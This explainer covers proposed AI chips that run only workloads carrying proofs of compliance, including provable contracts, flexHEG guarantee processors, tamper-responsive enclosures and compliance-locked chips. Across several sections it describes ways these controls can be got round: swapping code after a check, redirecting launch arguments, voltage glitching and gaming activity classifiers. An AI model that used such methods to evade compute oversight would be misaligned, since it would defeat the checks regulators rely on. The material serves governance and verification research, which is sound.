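# AI chips that run only workloads proven to meet safety rules

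## What it means for a chip to demand a proof

Proof-gating is a proposed safeguard for artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer chip runs a program only after a checker, built into the chip or placed beside it, has accepted a mathematical proof that the program obeys a stated rule. The chips are accelerators, processors that do the large matrix calculations of AI. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), especially NVIDIA's, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Because developers of leading models use accelerators by the thousand and very few companies can make them, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware gives regulators a better means of control than data or algorithms, which people can easily copy and share.

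No accelerator on sale runs only workloads proven to meet safety rules. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed AI GPUs that would run only software carrying a proof of its own compliance, and they acknowledged that some of the components did not yet exist. The most similar mechanism under development is a second processor that monitors an accelerator and can enforce rules on its use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded twenty hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and placed this mechanism among those that still lacked a working prototype. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU for data centres, has narrower checks. It verifies a signature on its own built-in software when it starts, and it can issue signed reports about its state.

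### From a line of Python to the chip

A modern AI model is a neural network, a sequence of calculations whose results depend on a very large table of learned numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. During inference, when people use the finished model, the accelerator constantly reads the weights but does not change them. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* gives the example of a model with 200 billion weights spread over 32 TPUs. For each step of output, the chips must move all 400 gigabytes of weights from memory into their matrix units, which takes at least about ten milliseconds.

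Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Multiplying a B-by-D matrix by a D-by-F matrix takes about 2BDF operations, since each of the BDF products needs one multiplication and one addition. Regulators use the total number of operations used in training as a rough proxy for a model's capability. The European Union's AI Act, as Ansari notes, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A full installation of 8,960 v5p TPUs, running at full speed at about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, would reach that threshold in 29 days.

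People who build models rarely write programs for the chip itself. They work in a framework, most often the Python library PyTorch, where they can multiply two matrices with one line of code. According to Mochi Lab's layer-by-layer account, PyTorch checks which device holds the matrices and what number format they use, then calls NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, which picks a ready-made program suited to the matrices' size. A small program like this that runs on the accelerator is called a kernel. A workload is everything a set of accelerators has to compute for one job, and it launches very many kernels.

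A compiler turns a kernel's source code into PTX, an instruction language for a hypothetical generic GPU, and then turns the PTX into machine code for one generation of chips. According to NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing*, an application can ship with both. If it has no machine code for the GPU at hand, the driver (the software on the host computer that controls the GPU) translates the PTX when the application starts or when it first needs the kernel. So the exact instructions that will run may not exist yet when somebody submits the job.

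Finn's *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* traces the launch of a kernel that adds two lists of 1,048,576 numbers, using 4,096 blocks of 256 threads, one thread for each pair of numbers. On the first launch, the driver copies the machine code into the GPU's memory. It then queues a launch descriptor containing the grid's dimensions and the addresses of the code and the kernel's arguments, and notifies the GPU by writing to its doorbell register. The GPU fetches the descriptor and starts work. This process relies on the firmware, the chip's built-in software, whose signature the H100 verifies at start-up. The launch descriptor contains nothing that shows whether the kernel is part of a chatbot's reply or a training run.

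### Specification, proof and checker

A specification is a precise, formal statement of the rule a program must obey. A proof is a formal argument, which a machine can check step by step, that the program obeys it. A proof checker is a small program that accepts valid proofs and rejects all others.

Finn's kernel is simple enough to show all of this. Each thread works out its own number, i, by multiplying its block's number by 256 and adding its position within the block. If i is less than n, the length of the lists, the thread adds a[i] to b[i] and stores the sum in c[i]. A useful specification would be that the kernel writes nowhere except c[0] to c[n−1]. The proof takes three steps:

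1. Only one instruction in the kernel writes to the GPU's main memory, and it writes to c[i].
2. A thread reaches that instruction only if i is less than n.
3. i is never negative. The largest value in this launch is 4,095 × 256 + 255 = 1,048,575, far below the limit of a 32-bit integer, so the sum cannot overflow and wrap round to a negative number.

A hurried programmer would leave out the third step, which depends on the size of the launch. With more than 8,388,608 blocks of 256 threads, some values of i would wrap round to negative numbers, pass the test "less than n" and point to places outside the list. Tests at ordinary sizes would not reveal this error. A checker that applied the rules of 32-bit arithmetic would reject a proof that lacked this step.

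Checking a proof like this is mechanical, because it only requires confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a verifier for the proof system MetaMath that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. Finding a proof is harder, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed.

A result from July 2026 shows how wide the gap can be. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, rules that move every point of a space to another point by means of polynomial formulas. It held that if such a map never folds or crushes the space around any point, in the precise sense that a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, then another polynomial map undoes it. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* dates the general form to 1939 and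 recalls several claimed proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors. A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's model Fable, then found a counterexample short enough for one social media post. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
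- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map that sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can confirm this by hand, and confirming that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere takes a page of school algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) did the check by machine in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and record that others had posted their own checks on the day of the announcement.

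Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing power, though. Anthropic also produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes running out of memory while trying to check it and succeeding only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

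A checker's acceptance shows that a theorem has a valid proof, but people often read more into it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's official manual, The Lean Language Reference, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Xena gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This error is harmless because the checker won't accept a proof of a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than its author meant is more dangerous. Of the roughly 290 AI-generated papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have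 assumed so.

A program can also meet its specification without doing what its designers wanted. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved it correct. Proof-finding has advanced since Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that no AI could yet verify code unaided. The specification requires that, for any data smaller than one gibibyte and at any compression level, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. This is a good specification, but a program that stored every file at full size would also satisfy it, because it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller.

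Accepting a proof requires some trust even when the statement is right. The Lean Language Reference lists the assumptions that remain under Lean's strictest procedure, including that Lean's logic is sound and that the core program implementing it has no bugs. Xena notes that this core has already had one such bug.

### Signatures, attestations and proofs

A certificate is any evidence submitted with a workload, and three kinds are common in this field. The first is a signature, which identifies who approved a program. The authority computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the file, and signs it with a secret key. A chip with the matching public key can then confirm the approval. The signature doesn't show what the program does, so it is still valid if the authority approved a faulty program.

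An attestation is a statement, signed by the chip, that identifies the chip and what it is running. On the H100, attestation relies on keys that NVIDIA fuses into the GPU during manufacturing. An attestation can be accurate even if the program is forbidden, so somebody still has to decide whether the program is acceptable.

A proof shows that a program has a property, regardless of who wrote the program or the proof. This makes proofs useful when the author is a stranger, a rival state or an untrusted AI system. But a proof is about the program's text and does not show that the chip is running exactly that text, so a chip that relied on proofs would also need something like attestation.

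### One model, one budget

Suppose a regulator and a developer agree on a rule for a group of accelerators. The chips may run an approved model, M, may never alter M's weights, and may spend at most N operations. A checker needs this as a specification. Let W be the memory that holds M's weights, and let the workload consist of kernel launches 1 to k. Then:

- the hash of the workload's kernels and weights equals the hash on record for M;
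- no launch writes to any address in W;
- ops(1) + ops(2) + … + ops(k) ≤ N, where ops(j) is the number of operations in launch j.

Checking the first line takes only a comparison. The second needs a proof because it covers every instruction of every launch, whatever users type into the model. The third could be checked with either a proof beforehand or a counter during the run. The exact wording matters, because a kernel that copied the weights elsewhere and trained the copy would still obey the second line. Only the first line rules out that kernel, because it covers every kernel in the workload. None of the three lines covers whether M's answers are safe, which is far harder to specify.

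The operator first submits the kernels, the weights, the list of launches and the proof. If the kernels are in PTX, the driver later translates them into machine code, so the proof is about code that the chip never executes. The operator therefore has to submit machine code, or the regulator has to trust the translator too.

Next the checker examines the proof. The regulator must supply the specification beforehand, because an operator who could submit it with the proof would choose one that was easy to satisfy. Lean's strictest procedure similarly has somebody write the theorem statement in a trusted setting, and the tool then confirms that the submitted proof proves that statement. A natural place for the checker would be the separate processor that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing into the same tamper-proof enclosure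 as the accelerator.

The third requirement is binding, which means the chip has to make sure that it executes what the checker accepted. The path that Finn traced shows two gaps. The driver copies the machine code into the GPU's memory at the first launch, which may come well after the check, so someone who controls the driver could substitute other code in between. The subtler gap is that arguments travel separately from the code. The kernel that adds two lists provably writes only to c[0] to c[n−1], but the launch decides where c is. If the launch points c at W, the same approved kernel, with the same hash and the same valid proof, overwrites M's weights. Binding therefore has to cover the arguments of each launch as well as the code, and the memory that holds both has to stay locked until the launch is over.

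Then the workload runs. If a counter enforces the third line, the chips must share a single total, since a thousand chips that each counted to N separately could use a thousand times the budget.

In the last step, the chip refuses to start the next kernel if the checker has rejected a proof, a launch departs from what the checker accepted, or the budget has run out. A rejected proof is weak evidence of wrongdoing. If the proof about the list-adding kernel left out its third step, the checker would reject it, even though the kernel, launched at that size, would be just as harmless. An operator whose program complies but whose proof has a gap gets the same refusal as one who is trying to retrain M.

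## Proposed designs, from provable contracts to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a procedure similar to the one just described, in which a chip checks a proof before it runs anything. Their 2023 proposal set out principles and left the hardware design to others. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, has had far more engineering work, with reports from 2024 and 2025 covering sensors, cooling and staffing. Its developers began with a similar aim, a device that would check every job against agreed rules without outside help. However, the device would mostly check measurements and declarations rather than proofs.

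### Hardware under contract

Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want computers to require proofs of much more ambitious properties than Necula had in mind. They define a provable contract as a rule that secure hardware checks before it allows a physical action, and they call hardware provably compliant when such a contract governs what it does. A provably compliant GPU could run only code that carries a proof that it meets the GPU's specification. Meta-contracts restrict how people may write or change contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure for updates or requiring every contract to obey local law.

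The GPU is one of many points where a proof of safety would be required. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The design program, the data centre's GPUs, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof, so the plot could fail at any of them. Their order of priority starts with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, ahead of GPUs.

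A provable contract can also accept evidence other than a proof about a program. Tegmark and Omohundro include signatures among the things the hardware might check. By their definition, a device that required only an authority's signature would be provably compliant, even if nobody had proved anything about the program it ran. For GPUs, however, they ask for proof-carrying code.

They base their argument for proof over testing on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because a computer has finitely many states, a safety property with no proof must have some way to be violated, and a capable enough AI may find it. This works for a machine that the axioms describe completely, but it gives little help in deciding whether to run a program, because the shortest proof may be far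 too long for anyone to find. An accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory has 2 to the power of 640 billion possible memory states. An attacker with a soldering iron can also make a real chip behave differently from the machine in the axioms, and the conclusion then no longer applies.

Their most contentious prediction is that the powerful code on such chips will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of a language model look too messy to verify. A neural network would still do the learning. An AI would then either write ordinary code that does the same job or use mechanistic interpretability to extract the algorithm from the network's weights. AI would also write the proof, while humans would keep control of the specification and the proof checker.

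Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of speed from this conversion. They attribute the strength of neural networks to training, which can follow a gradient towards better weights, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no such guide. On this view, a finished network is only one of many ways to do a lot of arithmetic in parallel. Their evidence is that neural networks do worse than older methods at basic tasks such as low-dimensional interpolation (estimating values between known points when there are few variables), but these tasks are far simpler than what a language model does. If nobody can turn a large model into ordinary code of similar ability, a GPU that required such code would exclude the models that developers now train and serve. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI able to write out all its own knowledge as code might already be as capable as the systems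 they want to control.

They leave most of the hardware open. They don't say where in a GPU the checker would sit, how the chip would confirm that it was executing the code in the proof, or how thousands of chips would check a rule about a job they shared. They list a rigorous framework for provably compliant hardware and formal models of tamper detection as unsolved problems. They also don't specify what a safe AI system is, and suggest starting with properties that are easy to write down, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Of the six applications they sketch, four would work with a clock, a location sensor or a supply of digital tokens, regardless of what the program did.

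### How flexHEG's aims changed

The flexHEG concept came from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, of the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). An early statement of it is a memo from August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024). It has two main requirements. Nobody should be able to get round the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo divides the device into four layers:

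- a secure processor that decides whether a job complies;
- connections that supply it with information, such as the accelerator's instructions, its performance counters and the time;
- tamper detection that can disable the chip;
- a power source that keeps the protections working when somebody unplugs the machine.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report from the same month, incorporates these layers into a fuller design. It puts the secure processor on its own chip, because outsiders could audit a small open-source chip more easily than part of a secret one, and manufacturers could reuse it with different accelerators. However, a thief could intercept accelerators before a factory attached the second chip, unless the two were cryptographically paired so that neither would work alone.

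By April 2025 the developers had lowered their aims. In the overview that opens a three-part series, Petrie and colleagues describe the original vision as a device that would enforce internationally agreed rules fully automatically, free of software bugs and impossible to tamper with. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. They judged this probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, since someone searching a computer system for security flaws runs the same calculations whether they plan to repair the flaws or exploit them. Many safety properties are also too vague for a device to evaluate while an adversary tries to fool it. And because nobody could justify complete trust in an untried device, inspectors would have to visit, which requires a register of owners and locations.

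The first two of these problems apply equally to a chip that requires proofs, because no theorem about a kernel covers its user's intentions.

The 2025 design therefore offers two modes. In verification mode, the owner uses the device to back up claims about past or present use, such as a claim that a model's training stayed under a certain number of operations, and can keep other details private. In enforcement mode, the device blocks work that would break the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro's GPU has only the enforcement mode. Petrie and colleagues think many international agreements could do without enforcement, because a state that knows it will be caught has less reason to cheat.

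### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The secure processor was renamed the guarantee processor in 2025. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) give it a reliable clock, a random number generator, cryptographic hardware and start-up checks that reject unsigned or outdated firmware. It can be slow compared with an accelerator. They suggest that it should be able to repeat the work of one streaming multiprocessor, a block of computing cores. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU has 192 of these, so the guarantee processor could recalculate about half a per cent of the GPU's work.

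Rival states would worry about a hidden backdoor in a chip with this much power over their computing. One remedy is to publish the design and compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Another is to buy three processors from different manufacturers and have them vote, although a single compromised one might then be able to sabotage the accelerator. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a version for two blocs that don't trust each other. Each bloc would build a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. They suggest that an increase in overhead from, for example, 5% to 10% would not make the proposal unworkable.

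The secure enclosure protects the guarantee processor and the accelerator from physical tampering, and its design depends on what the parties want to guarantee. A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows afterwards that somebody has opened it, is enough for verification if inspectors visit and the other parties can wait for the result. It may need only seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that an operator could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

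A tamper-responsive enclosure responds to an attack as it happens. A fine conducting mesh runs through its walls, and sensors detect the change in the mesh's resistance or capacitance when a drill cuts through. The device then erases its secret keys or disables the accelerator. Rules about future use need this kind of enclosure, because a state that had openly abandoned an agreement wouldn't care whether inspectors later found a broken seal.

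An option between the two is to build a physical fingerprint, called a physically unclonable function, into the enclosure. The device calculates its secret key from this fingerprint, so cutting the wall destroys the key without the need for a battery. However, calculating the key might take seconds, while active sensors respond in closer to milliseconds.

Tamper-responsive enclosures already protect small cryptographic processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold the only four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because training an illegal model would require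 opening thousands of enclosures, while stealing a model may require opening only one.

Accelerators are also much harder to seal than cryptographic processors. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. In a sample calculation in the 2024 interim report, an older 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres would run 42°C hotter than the outside of its box if the heat had to pass through a copper wall two centimetres thick. Air cooling needs openings, which the designers would fill with metal foam so that no tool has a straight path in.

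Maintenance is the other difficulty. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 GPUs and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, technicians can swap a faulty unit as they do now. A sealed cabinet of 72 accelerators would be quicker to design, but it would need spare chips inside because nobody should open it to replace faulty ones.

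### The interlock and the network card

An interlock is a guarantee processor on the accelerator's data path. If everything that enters the accelerator must pass through the interlock, it can read or block that traffic without relying on the accelerator's own reports. The design doesn't depend on the accelerator's internal workings, so it could work with chips from several companies. The interlock can also control which accelerators work together by managing the encryption keys for the links between chips.

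The interlock has to keep up with the data passing through it, which limits where it can go. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs and 128 with the wider network. An interlock between the chip and its memory could monitor the most data but would also have to work the fastest.

Petrie and Aarne's preferred option for retrofitting is the network interface controller, the card that connects an accelerator to other servers. These cards already have programmable processors and encryption hardware, and data centres can swap them for another company's, as Amazon does in its servers with Blackwell GPUs. Amazon's Nitro cards also serve as a security boundary between customers who share a machine. But the large cloud companies have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be expensive to replace with a flexHEG version.

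A network card is well placed to count chips and follow traffic between servers, but not to close the gaps between check and launch that Finn's trace revealed, because the driver sends launch descriptors to the GPU without going through the card. The card would have to read the GPU's memory to find out what was running, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might fake such readings.

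Processors already inside the GPU have better access to what the chip is running. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small cores on each GPU for jobs such as security and communication with the driver, and some have full access to the chip's memory. But NVIDIA would have to write and sign the new firmware, which outsiders would find hard to audit.

### Cost, and four ways to deploy

Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements under six goals. The device should support guarantees about past and future work, withstand attack, accept authorised updates, contain no backdoors, place little burden on developers and be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They roughly guess that a tolerable cost increase would be 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% if companies need the device to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level political support.

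They compare four ways of adding flexHEG to accelerators:

| Version | What changes | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | The guarantee processor becomes part of the accelerator's chip or circuit board | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | Needs the manufacturer's help and cannot reach chips already in use |
| Retrofitted hardware | Technicians add a device to a finished accelerator or replace one of its parts | 2 to 4 years if integration is simple | An attacker can more easily separate it from the accelerator |
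| Firmware | Existing processors on the accelerator get new built-in software | 2 to 4 years if integration is simple | Relies on the chip's existing security, which outsiders cannot easily audit |
| Software | The checks run on the host computer, in a protected mode that can prove what software it loaded | Near term | The owner can run other software without the checks |

The weakness in the last row rules out this kind of software for gating. It can record a job accurately, but the owner can run the next job without it. Firmware can block jobs, because a chip with secure start-up loads only firmware that its manufacturer signed. An attacker with physical access might still get round this by disturbing the chip's voltage during the signature check so that it wrongly passes.

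For integrated hardware, Petrie and Aarne guess that it would take one to four years to put the changes into all the leading accelerator designs. Drawing on figures from the research group Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of a new generation until the previous one is no longer useful for developing leading models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin work in earnest. If they had begun in December 2026, the changeover would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

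In this scenario, new chips come to outnumber the old ones, so nobody has to destroy the old ones. NVIDIA's installed computing power was growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if production of the old chips stopped on launch day, they would make up about a tenth of total computing power after 2.7 years and about a twenty-fifth after 3.9. If growth slowed, this would take longer. The old chips would remain usable for smaller models, and each year developers can do more with the same amount of computing.

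Petrie and Aarne propose a $10–100 million programme for an outside team, with four projects: a tamper-evident enclosure, an open-source guarantee processor, an accurate record of what accelerators compute, and software that checks the record against the rules. Their estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts, which is a small effort by chip industry standards. They think the main uncertainty is how easily the result would fit modern hardware at short notice.

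### Compliance-locked chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other's large-scale use of AI chips. Three are technical: security features in the chips themselves, devices that read network traffic, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. The on-chip security features include "compliance-locked" chips, which refuse to run workloads that break the rules. These chips are meant to deal with hidden data centres, which inspectors cannot check because they don't know about them.

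In the simpler version, each chip signs certificates recording what it has computed, and slows itself down unless it regularly receives a signed confirmation that its owner is complying. The state checking compliance issues the confirmation after examining the certificates. This is a weaker barrier than a proof checker because the state judges the work only after it is done. If confirmations lasted three months, a developer could run a forbidden job for up to three months before the chips slowed down. Baker and colleagues also mention a more ambitious version with fully automated checks on the chip, which is much closer to proof-gating, but they don't design it.

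They have serious doubts about relying on the accelerator's own security. Designers of fast chips have a commercial reason to put performance ahead of security, and the security record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing technologies. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

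A state could instead lock a whole server, with separate devices inside a sealed case doing the monitoring. Baker and colleagues put the early flexHEG proposals in this category. The separate devices can come from a trusted supply chain, and their designers can put security first. But the devices have to infer the accelerator's activity from outside, which leaves a margin of error. Baker and colleagues think such methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. Either kind of lock works only on chips that have it, so states would still need to find the factories and the older data centres.

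### What would count as sufficient evidence

In Tegmark and Omohundro's design, a GPU would accept a formal proof that a program meets the GPU's specification as sufficient evidence to run it. What counts as sufficient evidence for a flexHEG device depends on the rule and on how much the developer is willing to reveal.

An audit is the most demanding option for the developer. The device takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments and stores their hashes. Later the developer gives an auditor the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how each one led to the next. This gives the auditor strong evidence about past computations but requires the developer to give up a lot of privacy.

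At the other extreme, the device examines ordinary workloads and requires nothing from the developer. It measures signals such as clock cycles, power use and traffic between chips, and a classifier estimates what kind of job is running. The classifier sometimes rejects permitted jobs and accepts forbidden ones. A developer who openly breaks the rules can keep altering a forbidden job until the classifier accepts it. Cheating in secret is riskier, because regulators could later run a better classifier on the old logs.

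Declarations fall between these approaches. The developer describes each operation, and the guarantee processor checks a sample. If the processor recalculates one value in 192, chosen at random, someone who falsified a single value would escape detection 191 times out of 192, while someone who falsified a thousand would escape about once in 185 attempts. Sampling is therefore good at catching large deceptions but can miss a single forbidden write, which a proof that no launch writes to the model's weights would rule out.

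The last option limits what developers can write. They can use the hardware only through an approved software framework, which might offer no way to express a forbidden job. Like a proof, this prevents violations in advance. But somebody has to make sure the framework has no loopholes, and developers must give up any technique it doesn't support.

Formal proof has a smaller role in the flexHEG reports. The 2024 interim report mentions it as a possible way to find flaws in the secure processor itself, rather than to verify the programs the processor guards. A proof about the processor would also be valuable in a proof-gated chip, because a flaw in the processor that runs the checker could let an attacker skip the check.

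### From paper to hardware

The 2024 memo set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The interim report mentions work on demonstration units made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 each, with the AI processor making up most of the cost. These units were never meant to meet the full security requirements. ARIA then commissioned the three 2025 reports, and by April 2025 a prototype could measure an accelerator's power use in detail. That prototype is a bolt-on monitor, which is much simpler than an interlock in a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor was still unbuilt in Ansari's April 2026 grading, so large-scale use by 2027 now looks very unlikely.

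Software versions are further along. Petrie and Aarne describe work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that uses keys inside processors to sign a record of the code and data that went into a model. Baker and colleagues note that an open-source tool of this type with limited functions has existed since 2023. These tools provide attestations rather than proofs.

NVIDIA's Sentry monitor, from September 2026, is a commercial example of enforcement on a separate processor. It runs on the company's BlueField processors, which handle networking and security tasks apart from the GPU. Sentry monitors AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks by themselves, but it does not check proofs.

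## Which properties of a workload can be proven

A chip that runs only proven workloads needs a specification to check the proofs against, and Tegmark and Omohundro left most of theirs undefined. A specification worth enforcing must be precise enough for a checker to use, provable at the scale of real jobs, and connected to some danger. The easiest properties to prove concern how a program uses the machine, and they have little to do with danger. Regulators can learn more from a job's size and history, but proofs about these need hardware support. A trained model's behavior matters most, but proofs about it exist only for small networks or narrow sets of inputs. There is also no agreed formal definition of a harmless model.

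### Memory, isolation and limited resources

For launch j of a kernel, let A(j) be the set of memory addresses that the launch may use. Three basic properties are then easy to state:

- Memory safety: for every input and every thread, each address that launch j reads or writes lies in A(j).
- Isolation: if launches i and j belong to different customers, A(i) and A(j) have no address in common.
- Bounded resources: for every input, launch j stops after at most s(j) instructions.

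The three-step proof about the list-adding kernel showed that its writes are memory-safe. Such proofs need only the program, the size of the launch and the rules of the machine's arithmetic. Proofs about ordinary software already go further. The zlib proof that de Moura reports covers the program's output, which is generally harder to prove than memory safety.

Two customers with separate memory may still learn about each other from timing or power use, unless the specification also covers those. A training run for a very dangerous model can also be fully memory-safe. Memory safety is useful to a regulator mainly because it protects other checks. A kernel that cannot write outside its own area of memory cannot overwrite an approved model or reset a counter.

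### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to rule out proofs that workloads meet safety rules. It states that if some programs compute functions with a given property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property.

The same limit applies to questions about memory. Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program ever writes to W, the memory that holds a model's weights. Take any program P, confine it to separate memory, and add a last line that writes to W. The new program writes to W if and only if P finishes. The algorithm could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

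Petrie and Aarne mention the theorem as a limit on analysing programs before they run, and leave open how much it matters for accelerators. It matters little for a chip that requires proofs. The theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer about every program, but a proof checker may refuse harmless programs whose authors couldn't find a proof.

The chip's designers can also restrict what a program may contain. If every loop has a limit set before launch and no program can call itself, every program finishes, and nobody can write the arbitrary P that Turing's result requires. Most programmers would find this rule irritating, though AI developers would lose less because a training step for an ordinary network is a fixed list of matrix operations. But some questions that an algorithm can answer in principle, including questions about the behaviour of large neural networks, can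 still take far too long to answer in practice.

### Size, operations and number of chips

A compute graph is a record of the mathematical operations in a workload and the data that flows between them. Each piece of data is a tensor, a block of numbers with a shape such as 8,192 by 1,024. If the developer declares the shapes, limits on a job become limits on sums:

- Model size: the sizes of all the weight tensors add up to at most P.
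- Operations: the costs of all the operations in the graph add up to at most N.
- Chips: the graph assigns work to at most C accelerators.

Consider a plan to train a language model with 70 billion parameters (weights) on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that such models read. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

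The factor of six comes from matrix multiplication, which takes two operations per weight per token. Training adds two more multiplications of the same size, one to work out how each weight contributed to the error and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. The total is a little under two-thirds of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ above which US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a model (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

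A checker could not accept the rule of thumb as a bound, because it leaves out some of the arithmetic. A real bound starts from the shapes. Suppose the developer declares 80 identical layers, each with these weight matrices:

| Matrices in one layer | Shape of each | Weights in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for attention (queries and outputs) | 8,192 × 8,192 | 134 million |
| 2 for attention (keys and values) | 8,192 × 1,024 | 17 million |
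| 3 for the feed-forward block | 8,192 × 28,672 | 705 million |

That makes 856 million weights per layer and 68.5 billion in 80 layers. A final matrix of 8,192 by 128,256, used to score each possible next token, adds 1.05 billion. An input table of the same size brings the model to 70.6 billion, but the chip looks up entries in that table instead of multiplying by it.

For each token, the weight matrices take 2 × 69.5 billion = 139 billion operations. Attention also compares every token in a sequence with every other, and the number of operations this takes depends on the sequence's length. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, each layer does two more matrix multiplications that each take 2 × 8,192 × 8,192 operations per token, which adds 21 billion over the 80 layers. One pass through the network takes 160 billion operations per token, and training takes three times as many. Training on 15 trillion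 tokens therefore takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is 15% more than the rule of thumb gave, but still below 10²⁵. A complete proof would add allowances for smaller operations, such as updating the weights, and would require a fixed number of training steps. It would hold for any training data, because none of the shapes depends on the data.

The proof covers only the declared graph, so somebody also has to show that the kernels do what the graph describes. This looks manageable because accelerators perform few kinds of operation. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Google's TPUs, which mainly support tensor operations, ordinary arithmetic and a few functions such as exponentials. If a library had one kernel for each kind, with proofs of its result and resource use, developers could reuse those proofs in every workload.

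A proof about a workload's graph can't establish how many chips the whole job uses. The graph may list 1,000 accelerators while another 1,000 work on the other half of the job. O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypting the links between chips so that the hardware could confirm which chips work together and limit how many can.

### Static and dynamic declarations

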